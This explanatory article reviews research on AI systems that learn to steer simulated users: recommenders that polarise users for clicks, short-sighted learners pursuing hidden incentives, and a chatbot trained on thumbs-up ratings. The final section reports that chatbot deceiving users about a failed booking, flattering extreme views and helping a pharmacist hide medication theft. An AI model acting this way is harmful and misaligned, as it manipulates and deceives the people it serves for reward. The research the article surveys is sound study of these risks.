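# What AI systems that manipulate simulated users show about manipulation of real people

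## Simulated users and the claims drawn from them

A simulated user is a computer program that stands in for a person while researchers train or test an AI system. Researchers use simulated users to study chatbots, which run on large language models, and recommender systems, which pick the posts, videos or products a website shows each visitor. In several experiments since 2020, the AI system learned to change its simulated users' preferences, beliefs or actions because doing so raised the score it was trained to maximise. Steering is a neutral word for this behaviour, which may or may not amount to manipulation.

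Researchers disagree about what these results imply for real people. A simulation may show only that a training objective can reward manipulation, or it may be a reason to expect manipulation from products people already use. Much of the disagreement depends on what the simulated user is and who decided how it reacts.

### The training loop

Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. The system's policy is the rule it learns for choosing what to show or say in each situation.

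*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes how a news recommender learns from its users. The policy reads the current state, typically a record of the user's recent clicks, and recommends an article. The user clicks or does not, the record changes, and the program computes a reward from the change. The learning algorithm uses the reward to update the policy before the next round. The policy maximises r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ at zero, only the next click matters, but with γ near one, the policy can get a higher total by giving up a click now for several later.

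A record of clicks doesn't show why a user clicked. Kasirzadeh and Evans illustrate this with two students, Alice and Bob, who click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicks because politics interests her, and Bob because his friends are in the photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The model therefore needs another variable for the opinions behind the clicks. Recommendations can change this variable, since what people read affects what interests them. The rule by which a user's tastes or opinions change in response to the system is called the preference dynamics. Recommendations can therefore affect reward by changing the user's tastes or opinions. A training set-up contains a control incentive when the system can affect some variable and doing so can raise reward.

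In their simulation, one user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one. Right-wing articles make this user more partisan, which raises the chance of a left-wing click, up to a ceiling of 75%. Without discounting, a policy that recommends thirty left-wing articles and no right-wing ones gets an expected 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. If, for illustration, ten right-wing articles were enough to reach the ceiling, a policy that showed those ten first and then twenty left-wing articles would get an expected 10 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.75 = 16 clicks. Polarising the user would therefore produce more clicks, even though nobody instructed the policy to do it.

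A chatbot's loop has the same parts. In Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, a simulated user describes a situation, the chatbot replies, and a language model playing the user rates the reply from 1 to 10. The reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. The researchers treat the best-scoring sixteenth of conversations as if they had earned a thumbs-up and the worst sixteenth as if they had earned a thumbs-down, retrain the chatbot on both, and repeat the process with the new version. When the user asks about a risky act, such as trying gambling, a separately prompted model estimates how likely the user is to go through with it, and the outcome enters the rest of the conversation, so the chatbot's replies can change what the simulated user does.

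### Click models and role-playing models

*RecSim* (Mladenov and Hsu, 2019) describes Google's toolkit for building hand-written click models, which are sets of formulas. Each simulated user has hidden features (such as interests and satisfaction), a choice model that selects an item from the list offered, and a transition model that changes the user's state afterwards.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) chose every term in their model of the user, including how preferences drift. They represent a user's preferences as a vector u and an item as a vector x, and the user's engagement with the item is the product xᵀu. The user picks item x with probability proportional to P(x)·exp(βxᵀu), where P(x) is the item's share of the list and β sets how consistently the user chooses the best match. After each round,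 the user drifts towards more "convenient" preferences, ones that the expected future recommendations will satisfy, while giving some weight to current tastes.

Some click models are deliberately crude. In *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users*, Yao, Halpern and colleagues (2020) include a "lazy" user who always accepts the top item, because this user has no preferences and their path therefore isolates the recommender's influence. The researchers argue that a realistic user model is at least as hard to build as a good recommender, and that extreme test users are useful even without a realistic model.

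Role-playing language models use a prompt instead of formulas. The prompt gives the model a character and a situation, and the model writes the user's messages, scores the chatbot's replies, or both. Williams and colleagues had a second language model invent the characters. Some were gameable users, meaning users whom a chatbot can lead by harmful means to give positive feedback. They asked the second model to give these users traits implying that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and to make the other users independent.

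In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a chatbot on 500 user profiles, each with a goal hidden from the chatbot. In the standard mix, 24.6% of the users wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. When the researchers varied that share between zero and a half, chatbots trained with a larger share more readily excused people who were at fault. The mix of simulated users, like the reward formula, therefore affects what the chatbot learns.

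A role-playing model also has habits that its designers did not specify. Developers train assistants on such models, even though prior studies cited in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) found them predictable, cooperative and well organised in ways that people are not.

### Why not use people?

Researchers simulate users partly because experiments on the public would be expensive. To run the chatbot experiment on real users, Williams and colleagues would have had to repeatedly release a half-trained version, collect ratings and retrain it. The ethical obstacle is worse, since some of their scenarios involve drug use and violence, and a chatbot that learned to encourage either would be encouraging real people to do so.

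Researchers also have a scientific reason to simulate users, even when the topic is harmless. Nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly, only clicks and ratings. Carroll and colleagues needed to check whether their method recovered users' preferences correctly, so they needed users whose preferences they already knew. A simulator can store those preferences. For example, *T-RECS* (2021), an open-source tool, keeps each user's actual preferences in one data structure and the algorithm's predictions in another.

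When a recommender keeps retraining on data from real users, it becomes hard to tell whether it has learned about them, whether they have changed, or whether it has taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) raises this difficulty. In a simulation, researchers can rerun the same users with a different recommender and compare the results. They can't do this with old logs, which record only how users responded to what the original recommender showed them.

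Lucherini, Sun and colleagues point out in *Studying the societal impact of recommender systems using simulation* that users and algorithms evolve together over years, so observational studies of live platforms tend to capture only a snapshot and miss the feedback between the two. They also make clear that a simulation result describes a model rather than a real platform.

### What would make steering manipulation

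Manipulation has no agreed definition, even when it occurs between humans. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) characterises it along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Simulations measure some of these much better than others.

A system has an incentive to influence a person when doing so would increase the reward it receives in training. Simulation is well suited to identifying such incentives because the experimenter controls the whole set-up and can trace or compute every route from action to reward. But a system may still fail to act on an incentive for lack of data, training or capacity.

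In their sense, a system has intent only if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This definition is meant to separate systematic influence from accident, and it assumes nothing about consciousness or moral status. Simulations give partial access to intent in this sense. Kasirzadeh and Evans define exploitation by comparing the learned policy with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. An experimenter can remove that effect and retrain only in a simulator. If the policy changes, influence on users helped shape the original policy. Whether this counts as "planning" remains contested.

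Manipulation differs from open persuasion in its covertness, the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. A simulated user that is just a table of click probabilities has no awareness to measure. An experimenter can ask a language model playing the user whether it noticed the influence, but would need separate work to connect its answer to what people notice.

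Simulation can only partly establish harm. Harm can be defined by comparing how a person fares with how they would have fared without the system. A simulation can supply that comparison, for instance by running the same users with random recommendations, but it cannot determine which differences are bad. Carroll and colleagues (2023) mention software that orders mathematics exercises to improve learning. The software has an incentive to change students' beliefs, and it would be useless if it did not change them. So when a simulation shows a system steering users, it usually establishes only that influencing them increases the system's reward. Calling that influence manipulation requires further evidence or a judgement about values.

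### Five claims of rising strength

Arguments about these experiments often slide between statements that need very different evidence. It helps to separate five.

1. The training objective rewards steering under some preference dynamics.
2. A learning algorithm finds the steering policy in simulation.
3. Training on real people's feedback would find it too.
4. The policy would move real people.
5. Deployed systems do this often enough to cause harm.

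Claim 1 can be true while claim 2 is false. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive "present" if the behaviour would improve performance, "revealed" to a learner if that learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and "pursued" only if the learner does it. A recommender that never observes the later effects of its choices may not pursue an incentive that is present, so researchers run the training rather than relying on the diagram alone.

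Claim 3 depends on what real people reward, and simulated users are an uncertain guide to that. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, gave the same 165 customer-service tasks to 451 people and to 31 language models playing customers. On a 100-point index of resemblance to human users, the best model scored 76.0, against 92.7 for humans compared with one another. The models were too cooperative and gave more uniformly positive feedback than people did. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that people were less sycophantic in conversation than the chatbots they talked to, while simulated users were more sycophantic than the chatbots. (Sycophancy usually means a chatbot telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests, but here the measure covers both speakers.) Neither comparison tests whether people reward manipulation,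 but they make it unsafe to assume that people reward the same behavior as simulated users.

The claims are ordered by how much one has to know about the world outside the simulator to judge them. Claim 5 requires the most, since it depends on how companies train their systems, what their safeguards catch and how many users are susceptible. A claim does not always imply the one before it. Flattery might earn a thumbs-up without changing the user's opinions, in which case training on real feedback would find the policy even though it changes no one's opinions.

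Claims 1 and 2 together make an existence proof, which shows that something can happen under stated conditions but not how often those conditions hold. Claims 3 to 5 forecast what deployed systems will do to real people, and how often. *Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes two older models that show why existence proofs and forecasts require different qualities in a simulation. In the 1950s the US Army Corps of Engineers built a working hydraulic model of San Francisco Bay to judge a proposed dam, and calibrated it carefully against measurements from the Bay because its results had to hold for the real Bay. Thomas Schelling's model of neighbourhood segregation resembles no real city. It shows that a single preference among residents is enough to produce segregation, and extra realism would only have obscured that result.

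The three positions in the dispute differ over which kind of model the simulated user is:

- On the existence-proof view, the experiments establish that ordinary training objectives can reward steering and that ordinary algorithms can find it, and they are silent about frequency.
- On the forecasting view, real training has enough in common with the simulations, in its incentives and in the weaknesses of its users, that the results are grounds for expecting deployed systems to manipulate people.
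- On the sceptical view, the designers wrote the susceptibility into the simulator, so that a policy which exploits it provides little evidence about people.

A study of simulated users can wrongly conclude that deployed systems will manipulate people, or wrongly conclude that they will not. The first error, a false alarm, can occur when a policy exploits a simulator artifact, meaning a response that real people would not give. The second, false reassurance, can occur just as easily. If the simulator's formulas hold every user's tastes fixed, no policy can shift them, even one that would shift a real person's tastes.

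## The view that simulation proves an incentive exists

A system trained only to maximize clicks can have an incentive to change people's opinions, even though opinions are not part of its objective. A single simulated case in which the system earns more clicks by changing opinions is enough to show this, even if the simulated people are crudely modeled. This reading of the experiments is hard to attack because it is so modest. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, gave simulated recommenders rewards that deliberately encouraged manipulation, but wrote that the work was not meant to prove that such tampering was happening, or even that it was possible with current systems.

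Researchers can show that an objective rewards steering with a diagram and some arithmetic, but they need a training run to show that a learning algorithm finds the steering policy.

### Control incentives in causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram shows which variables in a decision problem affect which others. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses three kinds of node. A decision node stands for what the system chooses, a utility node for what training maximises, and a structure node for any other relevant variable. An arrow into a decision node marks information the system has when it chooses, and any other arrow means that one variable directly affects another.

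In their example, a recommender chooses posts to maximise clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's later opinions. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows a control incentive over a variable exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to a utility node. The user's later opinions lie on such a path. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but no path leads to them from the posts, so the recommender cannot control them.

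The formal definition compares two expected rewards. Let U be the total reward under an optimal policy, X the user's later opinions, and X_d the opinions the user would have had after some other choice of posts, d. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy,

E[U with X set to X_d | what the system observes] ≠ E[U | what the system observes].

The test keeps the posts that the best policy would show but gives the user the opinions that different posts would have produced. If the expected number of clicks changes, the choice of posts affects reward through the user's opinions. The test leaves out any clicks lost in changing those opinions. Polarising a user might lose three clicks now and add only two later, and opinions would still pass the test.

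Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that although a diagram supports firm conclusions without any numbers, the lack of numbers means it cannot show which of two incentives is stronger. Whoever draws it must also know the causal links. They consider this manageable because many of the links follow from how the designers built the system. The arrow from posts to opinions, however, depends on how people react to what they read.

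### Learnable and exploited tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans use these diagrams to define user tampering, their term for a recommender steering users' opinions to get more engagement in the long run. In their diagram, a path runs from each recommendation through the user's hidden opinions and click record to the reward. User tampering is "learnable" if affecting preferences in this way can raise the reward. A policy "exploits" user tampering if the same training would have produced a different policy had recommendations been unable to affect preferences. They say that learnability is necessary but not sufficient for exploitation.

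Cost is one reason it isn't sufficient. Another is that the algorithm may optimize over too short a period to connect a recommendation with much later clicks, or may never try the right sequence of recommendations.

The definition of exploitation excludes changes in taste that are only side effects. A recommender that shows someone cooking videos may make them keener on cooking, but this isn't exploitation if it would have shown the same videos to a person with fixed tastes. However, exploitation under this definition need not be harmful. Suppose that people tire of a topic when they see too much of it, and a recommender learns to vary its suggestions for that reason. Its policy would differ from the one learned on users who never tire, so it would count as exploiting the user's changing preferences, although few people would object.

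### The thirty-recommendation experiment

To find out whether an algorithm would exploit tampering where it was learnable, Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small news recommender. In each episode it makes 30 recommendations to one user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. It observes only six counts, namely how many articles it has recommended from each source and how many of them the user has clicked. Each click earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.999, so a click at the end of the episode is worth almost as much as a click now. Five simulated users start with these chances of clicking:

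| Simulated user | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Each time a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, their chance of clicking on left-wing articles rises by between 1% and 10%, or 5.5% on average. Left-wing articles have the same effect on right-wing users' chance of clicking on right-wing articles. Nothing else changes anyone's preferences, and the effect never fades. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the direction of the effect on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues (2018), which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. They call the 0.75 cap on click probabilities arbitrary, and added it because a user who clicked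 on every article from their own side seemed unrealistic.

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates of the total future reward from taking each action in each state, and updates it after every step. Industrial systems would more likely use deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the older version because it provably converges towards the best policy. Deep Q-learning might have settled on a harmless policy even where tampering earned more, so a harmless result would have been impossible to interpret.

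The guarantee is weaker here because it applies only when the algorithm observes the full state of the environment, as Krueger and colleagues note in using a similar method. In this simulation, the users' opinions are hidden. The six counts do not fully determine them, because the counts leave out the user's starting preferences and the size of each shift is random. This would be a serious problem if the recommender had turned out to be harmless, but it matters little for an existence proof, which needs only one tampering policy like the one training found.

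Kasirzadeh and Evans evaluated the policy over 10,000 episodes with each user. With the four partisan users, it followed a three-phase strategy. For a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the episode on centrist and left-wing articles, and the user's reactions revealed which side they were on. In the second quarter it recommended mostly right-wing articles, though the user rarely clicked on them. In the second half it switched to mostly left-wing articles, which now drew extra clicks. For right-wing users, it did the reverse. Nobody had programmed the profiling phase or the timing of the switch.

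The centrist user serves as a check because the polarisation rule doesn't apply to them. The same policy recommended articles in proportion to this user's initial preferences, rather than articles likely to polarise them. This was still not ideal, because a policy that had correctly identified a centrist would have shown only centrist articles. The recommender may have misclassified some centrists as partisans after a few chance clicks, or it may not have fully converged.

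The three phases also appeared with four users not used in training, including an "extremely left" one who clicked on left-wing articles half the time and on others one time in twenty. Retraining the recommender several times produced the same strategy with small variations.

Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the trained policy with a much simpler one, which recommends at random for the first third of the episode and then always picks the source with the best click rate so far. The simple policy polarises users only by accident, yet it earned a similar total reward. They think this makes the result more concerning, because training repeatedly produced the harmful policy even though a harmless one was almost as good.

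The near-tie also suggests that tampering gained very few clicks. If the strong-left user saw roughly seven profiling articles split between left and centre, eight right-wing articles and fifteen left-wing ones, these would get about 1.8, 0.8 and 9.2 clicks at the average rate of polarisation, or 11.8 in total. A recommender that knew the user's politics from the start could get 12 by showing only left-wing articles. On this rough estimate, polarising the user gained slightly fewer clicks than the recommender lost while finding out which side they were on.

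### When steering pays

The arithmetic is simpler for a strong-left user whose politics the recommender already knows. Left-wing articles alone earn 12 clicks. Suppose instead that the recommender spends k steps on right-wing articles, at 0.1 clicks each, and that this raises the chance of a left-wing click to 0.75. The total is then

0.1k + 0.75(30 − k),

which beats 12 only if k is 16 or less. If the user needs 17 opposing articles to reach 0.75, the recommender has run out of time to profit.

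By the same sum, with k = 8, the raised rate r must satisfy 0.8 + 22r > 12, so it must exceed about 0.51. In the simulation, eight right-wing articles at the average effect raise the user's rate from 0.40 to about 0.61, well above the threshold.

Showing this user a single opposing article increases total reward if it raises the chance of a left-wing click by more than about 2.6%, and a longer polarising phase needs a larger effect per article. The average effect in the simulation is 5.5%, about twice that threshold. If Kasirzadeh and Evans had chosen 2%, the causal diagram would have been identical, and tampering would still have been learnable in the sense that opinions lay on a path to reward. But the policy that earned the most reward from this user would have left their opinions alone.

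The threshold also depends on episode length. For n recommendations it is 0.75/(n − 1), which falls from 2.6% at n = 30 to about 0.25% at n = 300. A recommender that serves the same users for a long time could therefore gain from very small shifts in their opinions, provided the shifts last. If opinions drift back after a few days, the required shift is larger.

The arbitrary cap barely affects the result. With it, the recommender can get at most about 14.8 clicks from this user, by showing eleven opposing articles first. Without it, the maximum is about 14.9. The result depends much more on how far each article moves the user and how long the change lasts. The simulation's designers chose both values, so it provides no evidence on whether real people move that far.

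### Short-sighted learners and hidden incentives

If steering users helps a system only in the long run, an obvious precaution is to train the system to maximize only the next click. Krueger and colleagues study what they call auto-induced distributional shift, in which a learning system changes the data it will later receive, for instance by changing its users. They built two very small "unit tests" to check whether short-sighted training keeps a system from acting on an incentive to cause such shifts.

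In one test, the learner has to guess two random numbers, each averaging zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them removes the randomness from the other at the next step. The learner can therefore make a worse guess now to get an easier task later, and it passes the test if it doesn't do this.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point immediately and adds a full point at the next step, so permanent cooperation earns 0 per step and permanent defection earns −0.5. Showing an opposing article now to get more clicks later involves the same trade-off. The discount factor is zero, so the learner should maximize only the current step's reward and always defect. If it mostly cooperates, it has learned to pursue later reward, which the zero discount factor was supposed to prevent.

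Ordinary learning algorithms almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common technique that trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and frequent replacement, the learners often failed. The reward formula had not changed and each learner was still short-sighted, but the selection step favoured learners that were benefiting from earlier sacrifices.

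Q-learning could fail even without population-based training. With a discount factor of zero, 10 of 30 runs ended up cooperating most of the time. This happened because the learner usually repeats its last move, so its data consist mostly of cooperation following cooperation and defection following defection, which makes cooperation look better than it is. The failures occurred only when Krueger and colleagues used a contrived start, giving the learner one artificial memory and fixing its initial state. Otherwise, it always learned to defect.

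These tests involve no real people, so they provide no evidence about them. They do strengthen the modest reading, because they show that a designer cannot rule out steering merely by setting the discount factor to zero. They also make the existence claim less trivial, because it is far from obvious that a learner trained to ignore future reward will give up reward now to get more later, even though it is easy to write down a game that rewards doing so.

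Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. When a user sees an article, their loyalty, which determines how often users of that type return, rises with their interest in the article. Their interest in its topic also rises, whatever the topic, at the expense of their other interests. The recommender is a small neural network that predicts which article the user will choose. Across 20 trials, population-based training made the predictions more accurate sooner, and users' interests shifted earlier, faster and further. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated the audience.

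Krueger and colleagues stress that some shift happens in this environment "by construction", since every recommendation increases interest in its topic. They claim that population-based training increases the shift. A more accurate recommender shows users more of what they like, and this alone changes them more, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training below 60% accuracy and more above it. They suggest that only fairly strong learners can pick up the incentive. They also describe the environment as an "extremely crude representation of reality".

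### Removing the incentive

A better way to separate an incentive from a side effect is to remove the incentive and leave everything else in place. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, did this in the same news environment. They kept the population-based training but scored each learner on how well its recommendations would have done if users' interests had stayed at their starting values. A learner could no longer improve its score by changing users' interests, although its recommendations still changed them. Two other versions instead used estimates of how interests would have developed, one under random recommendations and the other under a simple rule for natural drift.

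Over 100 runs, all three versions reduced the drift in users' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy. This is good evidence that the incentive had caused part of the original drift. But much of the drift remained, and even random recommendations produced some, because the simulated users grow fonder of whatever they see, whether or not the system gains from the change.

A simulation in which users' tastes shift therefore does not by itself show a control incentive. The researcher also needs to compare the system with one that has no such incentive, or at least test it on a user, like the centrist, on whom tampering cannot work.

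The comparison also exposed a weakness in "context swapping", a remedy that Krueger and colleagues had proposed. It rotates learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner gains later from reward it gave up earlier. Context swapping sharply reduced failures in the unit tests. In the news environment, Farquhar and colleagues found that it reduced drift at first by slowing learning, but eventually made the recommenders more accurate and increased drift.

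### What a how-possibly model contributes

Biologists have had a similar debate about abstract models. *Not Just a Theory* (Servedio, Brandvain and colleagues, 2014) defends proof-of-concept models, which restate a verbal argument in mathematics to check whether its assumptions lead to its conclusion. The paper argues that it is a mistake to ask how one would test such a model empirically, because the model itself tests the argument. Observation is still needed to show which assumptions hold in nature.

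Some verbal arguments fail this test. Biologists long assumed that animals that stay near their birthplace will evolve to help their neighbours indiscriminately, since many of the neighbours are relatives. A mathematical model then showed that competition between those relatives exactly cancels the benefit. The argument that a recommender will polarise people for clicks could have failed in much the same way, because it leaves out the clicks lost while polarising them. In the thirty-step example, those losses would outweigh the gains if the effect were 2%.

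Servedio and colleagues distinguish a model's critical assumptions, which are part of the hypothesis, from exploratory ones, which are worth varying, and logistical ones, which keep the model manageable. In the polarisation experiment, the critical assumption is that some recommendations change people in ways that make them click more later. The size of the effect and the length of the episode are exploratory, and the 0.75 cap is logistical. Servedio and colleagues hold that a model has no biological meaning if its critical assumptions have no support in data. By that standard, even the modest reading needs some evidence from outside the simulator. Critics who call such results circular are objecting to the critical assumption. Bail's findings give that assumption some support, at least for the direction of the effect.

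Philosophers of science distinguish explaining how something actually happened from explaining how it could happen. In *Toy models, dispositions, and the power to explain*, Verreault-Julien (2023) writes the first as "p because q" and the second as "possibly (p because q)". The paper's main example is Schelling's segregation model, in which residents want only about 30% of their neighbours to be like themselves. Some philosophers conclude that the model explains real segregation, because such mild preferences make real cities susceptible to it. Others say the model offers only a possible explanation, because nobody knows how this susceptibility interacts with other causes, such as housing discrimination.

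Verreault-Julien takes a middle position. The model may describe a real disposition of people's preferences to produce segregation, just as a mug is breakable even if it never breaks. But many people have much stronger preferences than the model assumes, and discrimination may produce segregation even without mild preferences. If cities would be segregated anyway, the disposition is real but isn't the reason they are segregated.

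This fits the recommender experiments well. A news service that plans ahead for clicks may have a disposition to polarise its readers that never shows, because the effect on each reader is too weak or because the learning algorithm never finds the strategy. Finding that a platform's users had become more polarised would not show that the disposition was responsible either. It might have happened without the recommender's incentive, as the users in Farquhar and colleagues' simulation drifted even when the recommendations were random.

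Possible explanations are still useful. From this one, a platform's engineers can learn what to measure, namely how much a recommendation changes later clicking and for how long. Anyone who says that a click-maximising recommender cannot be steering its users also now has to explain which condition fails, because it is no longer enough to say that nobody told it to steer them.

### Where Kasirzadeh and Evans go beyond an existence proof

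Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that the polarisation rule is a significant simplification and that they did not intend to simulate the effect accurately. They still conclude that user tampering is "almost unavoidably learnable" for commercially viable media recommenders built entirely on reinforcement learning, and that such recommenders are unlikely ever to be both viable and safe.

Kasirzadeh and Evans base their argument for this more on their diagrams than on their experiment. Commercial platforms reward their recommenders at least partly for what users observably do, such as clicking or sharing. Platforms that use reinforcement learning do so to account for how today's recommendation affects tomorrow's reward, and the system needs a record of users' behaviour to do this. That behaviour depends on users' opinions, which recommendations can change. A path therefore runs from recommendations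 through opinions to reward, so the system can learn to tamper with users' opinions. To remove the path, a platform would have to stop rewarding engagement, which Kasirzadeh and Evans consider commercially implausible, or stop planning ahead, which would defeat the purpose of reinforcement learning.

This is a fairly convincing argument that tampering is learnable, and it applies well beyond politics. One of the paper's examples is a recommender that gets people interested in basketball because a drinks advertisement set on a basketball court will then do better. But by the paper's own definitions, a system need not exploit a learnable strategy. To conclude from the path that a product is unsafe, one also needs to know that the effect on real people exceeds the break-even point and that a commercial algorithm, which is not guaranteed to converge, would find the strategy.

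The claim that safety and commercial viability are incompatible is even weaker. Farquhar and colleagues removed the incentive in a toy environment without losing accuracy, and Carroll and colleagues (2022) proposed penalising the preference shifts themselves. Neither method has been proven on a real platform. Farquhar and colleagues' approach requires a good estimate of how users' preferences would have developed without the recommender, which is easy to compute in a simulator but hard to estimate for real people. It is plausible that companies will keep rewarding engagement anyway, but simulations of users can't support that prediction.

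## The view that simulation supports a forecast

An existence proof doesn't show how often its conditions hold. People who expect deployed systems to manipulate users assume that companies train on clicks and ratings, that some people give high ratings to things that harm them, and that training is effective enough for a system to learn to identify those people. If these assumptions are true, the simulations are a reasonable guide to what real training will produce.

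### Russell's argument about predictable users

The best-known forecast predates most of the experiments. In *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book for general readers, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that an algorithm rewarded for clicks does better by making its users more predictable than by showing them what they already like. He took the argument to the US Senate in July 2023, writing in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* that "theoretical analysis and simulations suggest" that recommenders manipulate users through a long process of behaviour change. He added that people with extreme views are more predictable, so one would expect even an algorithm with no political leaning to polarise its users.

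A recommender can get more clicks from a user whose preferences are more predictable, even if that user is no more interested in reading overall. Suppose a user clicks on one in three articles about each of three topics. Whatever the recommender shows, thirty articles get about 10 clicks. Another user has the same average click rate across the topics, but clicks on 80% of the articles about one topic and 10% of those about each of the others. A recommender that knows this can get about 24 clicks from thirty articles by showing only the favored topic. A system that could turn the first user into the second would therefore more than double its reward.

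The reward depends on clicks, however, rather than on predictability itself. A person who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but produces no reward, and one who reads only about gardening can produce as much as a partisan. The system has an incentive to narrow people's tastes in whatever direction is easiest, which need not be political. The step from predictable to extreme, which Russell supports by appealing to common sense, is the weakest part of the argument.

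Russell cites the 2022 study by Carroll and colleagues, which he co-wrote, as evidence from simulations. The study attributes the incentive to change users to training over long horizons, which counts clicks far in the future as well as the next one, but Russell's testimony applies the conclusion to social media recommenders in general. Some platforms have tried such methods (Facebook has experimented with deep Q-learning to decide which notifications to send), but a recommender trained only on the next click has no direct incentive to change users for the sake of later clicks. Krueger and colleagues' tests show that this protection can fail, but they don't show that it usually does.

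A further objection is that any gain from changing a person's tastes might be too small to detect, since matching existing tastes is rewarded immediately while changing them is slow and uncertain. If a shift in taste raises the click rate from 10% to 10.5%, an experimenter would need roughly 58,000 recommendations in each of two groups to detect the difference with reasonable confidence. No single user supplies that much data, but a large platform pools data from millions of people and could detect a much smaller effect. It is harder for the algorithm to determine which of many earlier recommendations caused the change.

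Clicks can also rise later without any change in what people want. Introducing someone to an unfamiliar video channel will lead to clicks on its later videos, so a recommender that plans ahead has an incentive to make such introductions. Russell makes the stronger claim that the algorithm alters the preferences themselves.

Russell has stated the hypothesis with varying confidence. In his spoken opening statement, published as *AI Regulation* (2023), he told senators as fact that social media algorithms had learned to maximise clicks "by manipulating human users and polarizing societies". In a later statement to the Senate, he listed the gradual modification of people's "preferences and personalities" among the risks of existing systems. Yet he wrote in his written testimony that secrecy at social media companies prevents the large-scale experiments that would test the hypothesis. The word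 "suggest" was therefore appropriate, and only field tests can justify a stronger claim.

### Training a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

The chatbot experiment by Williams and colleagues supports the forecasting view better. Its simulated users discuss ordinary problems in ordinary language, and its reward resembles the thumbs-up ratings that companies already have. These ratings cost a company nothing to collect, and it can expect training on them to make its product more popular and more personal.

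The training method is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, which needs only a "good" or "bad" label on each reply. Older methods compare two replies to the same message, and a company with a thumbs-up button rarely has such pairs. For a reply y to a message x, KTO calculates

r = log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the reply and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under a frozen reference copy. If training has made the reply more likely, r is positive. Leaving aside some weights, a thumbs-up reply adds σ(β(r − z)) to the total that training maximises, and a thumbs-down reply adds σ(β(z − r)). Here z estimates how far the model has drifted from the copy overall, β controls how sharply the score responds, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Good replies therefore become more likely and bad ones less likely, but the curve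 flattens at both ends, so a reply that has already moved a long way gets little further push. The design borrows from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's theory of how people value gains and losses.

Williams and colleagues ran KTO in repeated rounds on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. The four settings and 28 sub-environments (such as gambling or flight booking) provided about 128,000 different opening states, so the chatbot never saw the same one twice in a run.

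| Setting | Sub-environments | Opening states | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | 12 | 76,800 | Encourage a harmful habit the user wants to indulge |
| Booking-assistance | 4 | 12,800 | Hide a failed booking or talk the user out of the purchase |
| Action-advice | 8 | 25,600 | Leave out the drawbacks of a risky act the user is considering |
| Political-questions | 4 | 12,800 | Agree strongly with the user's politics, however extreme |

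In one therapy-talk conversation, a pharmacist with a scratch-card addiction is thinking of selling the pharmacy's medication to pay for more tickets. The trained chatbot calls the plan clever, describes the theft as a temporary loan and advises on managing the inventory so that nobody notices. In booking-assistance, the booking tool always returns an error that the user cannot see. The chatbot sometimes claims that the booking has gone through, sometimes carries on as if nothing has happened, and sometimes questions whether the user really wants to go. In action-advice, the user is unsure whether to do something, such as try online bingo to relax, and the chatbot greatly increased the share of users who went ahead.

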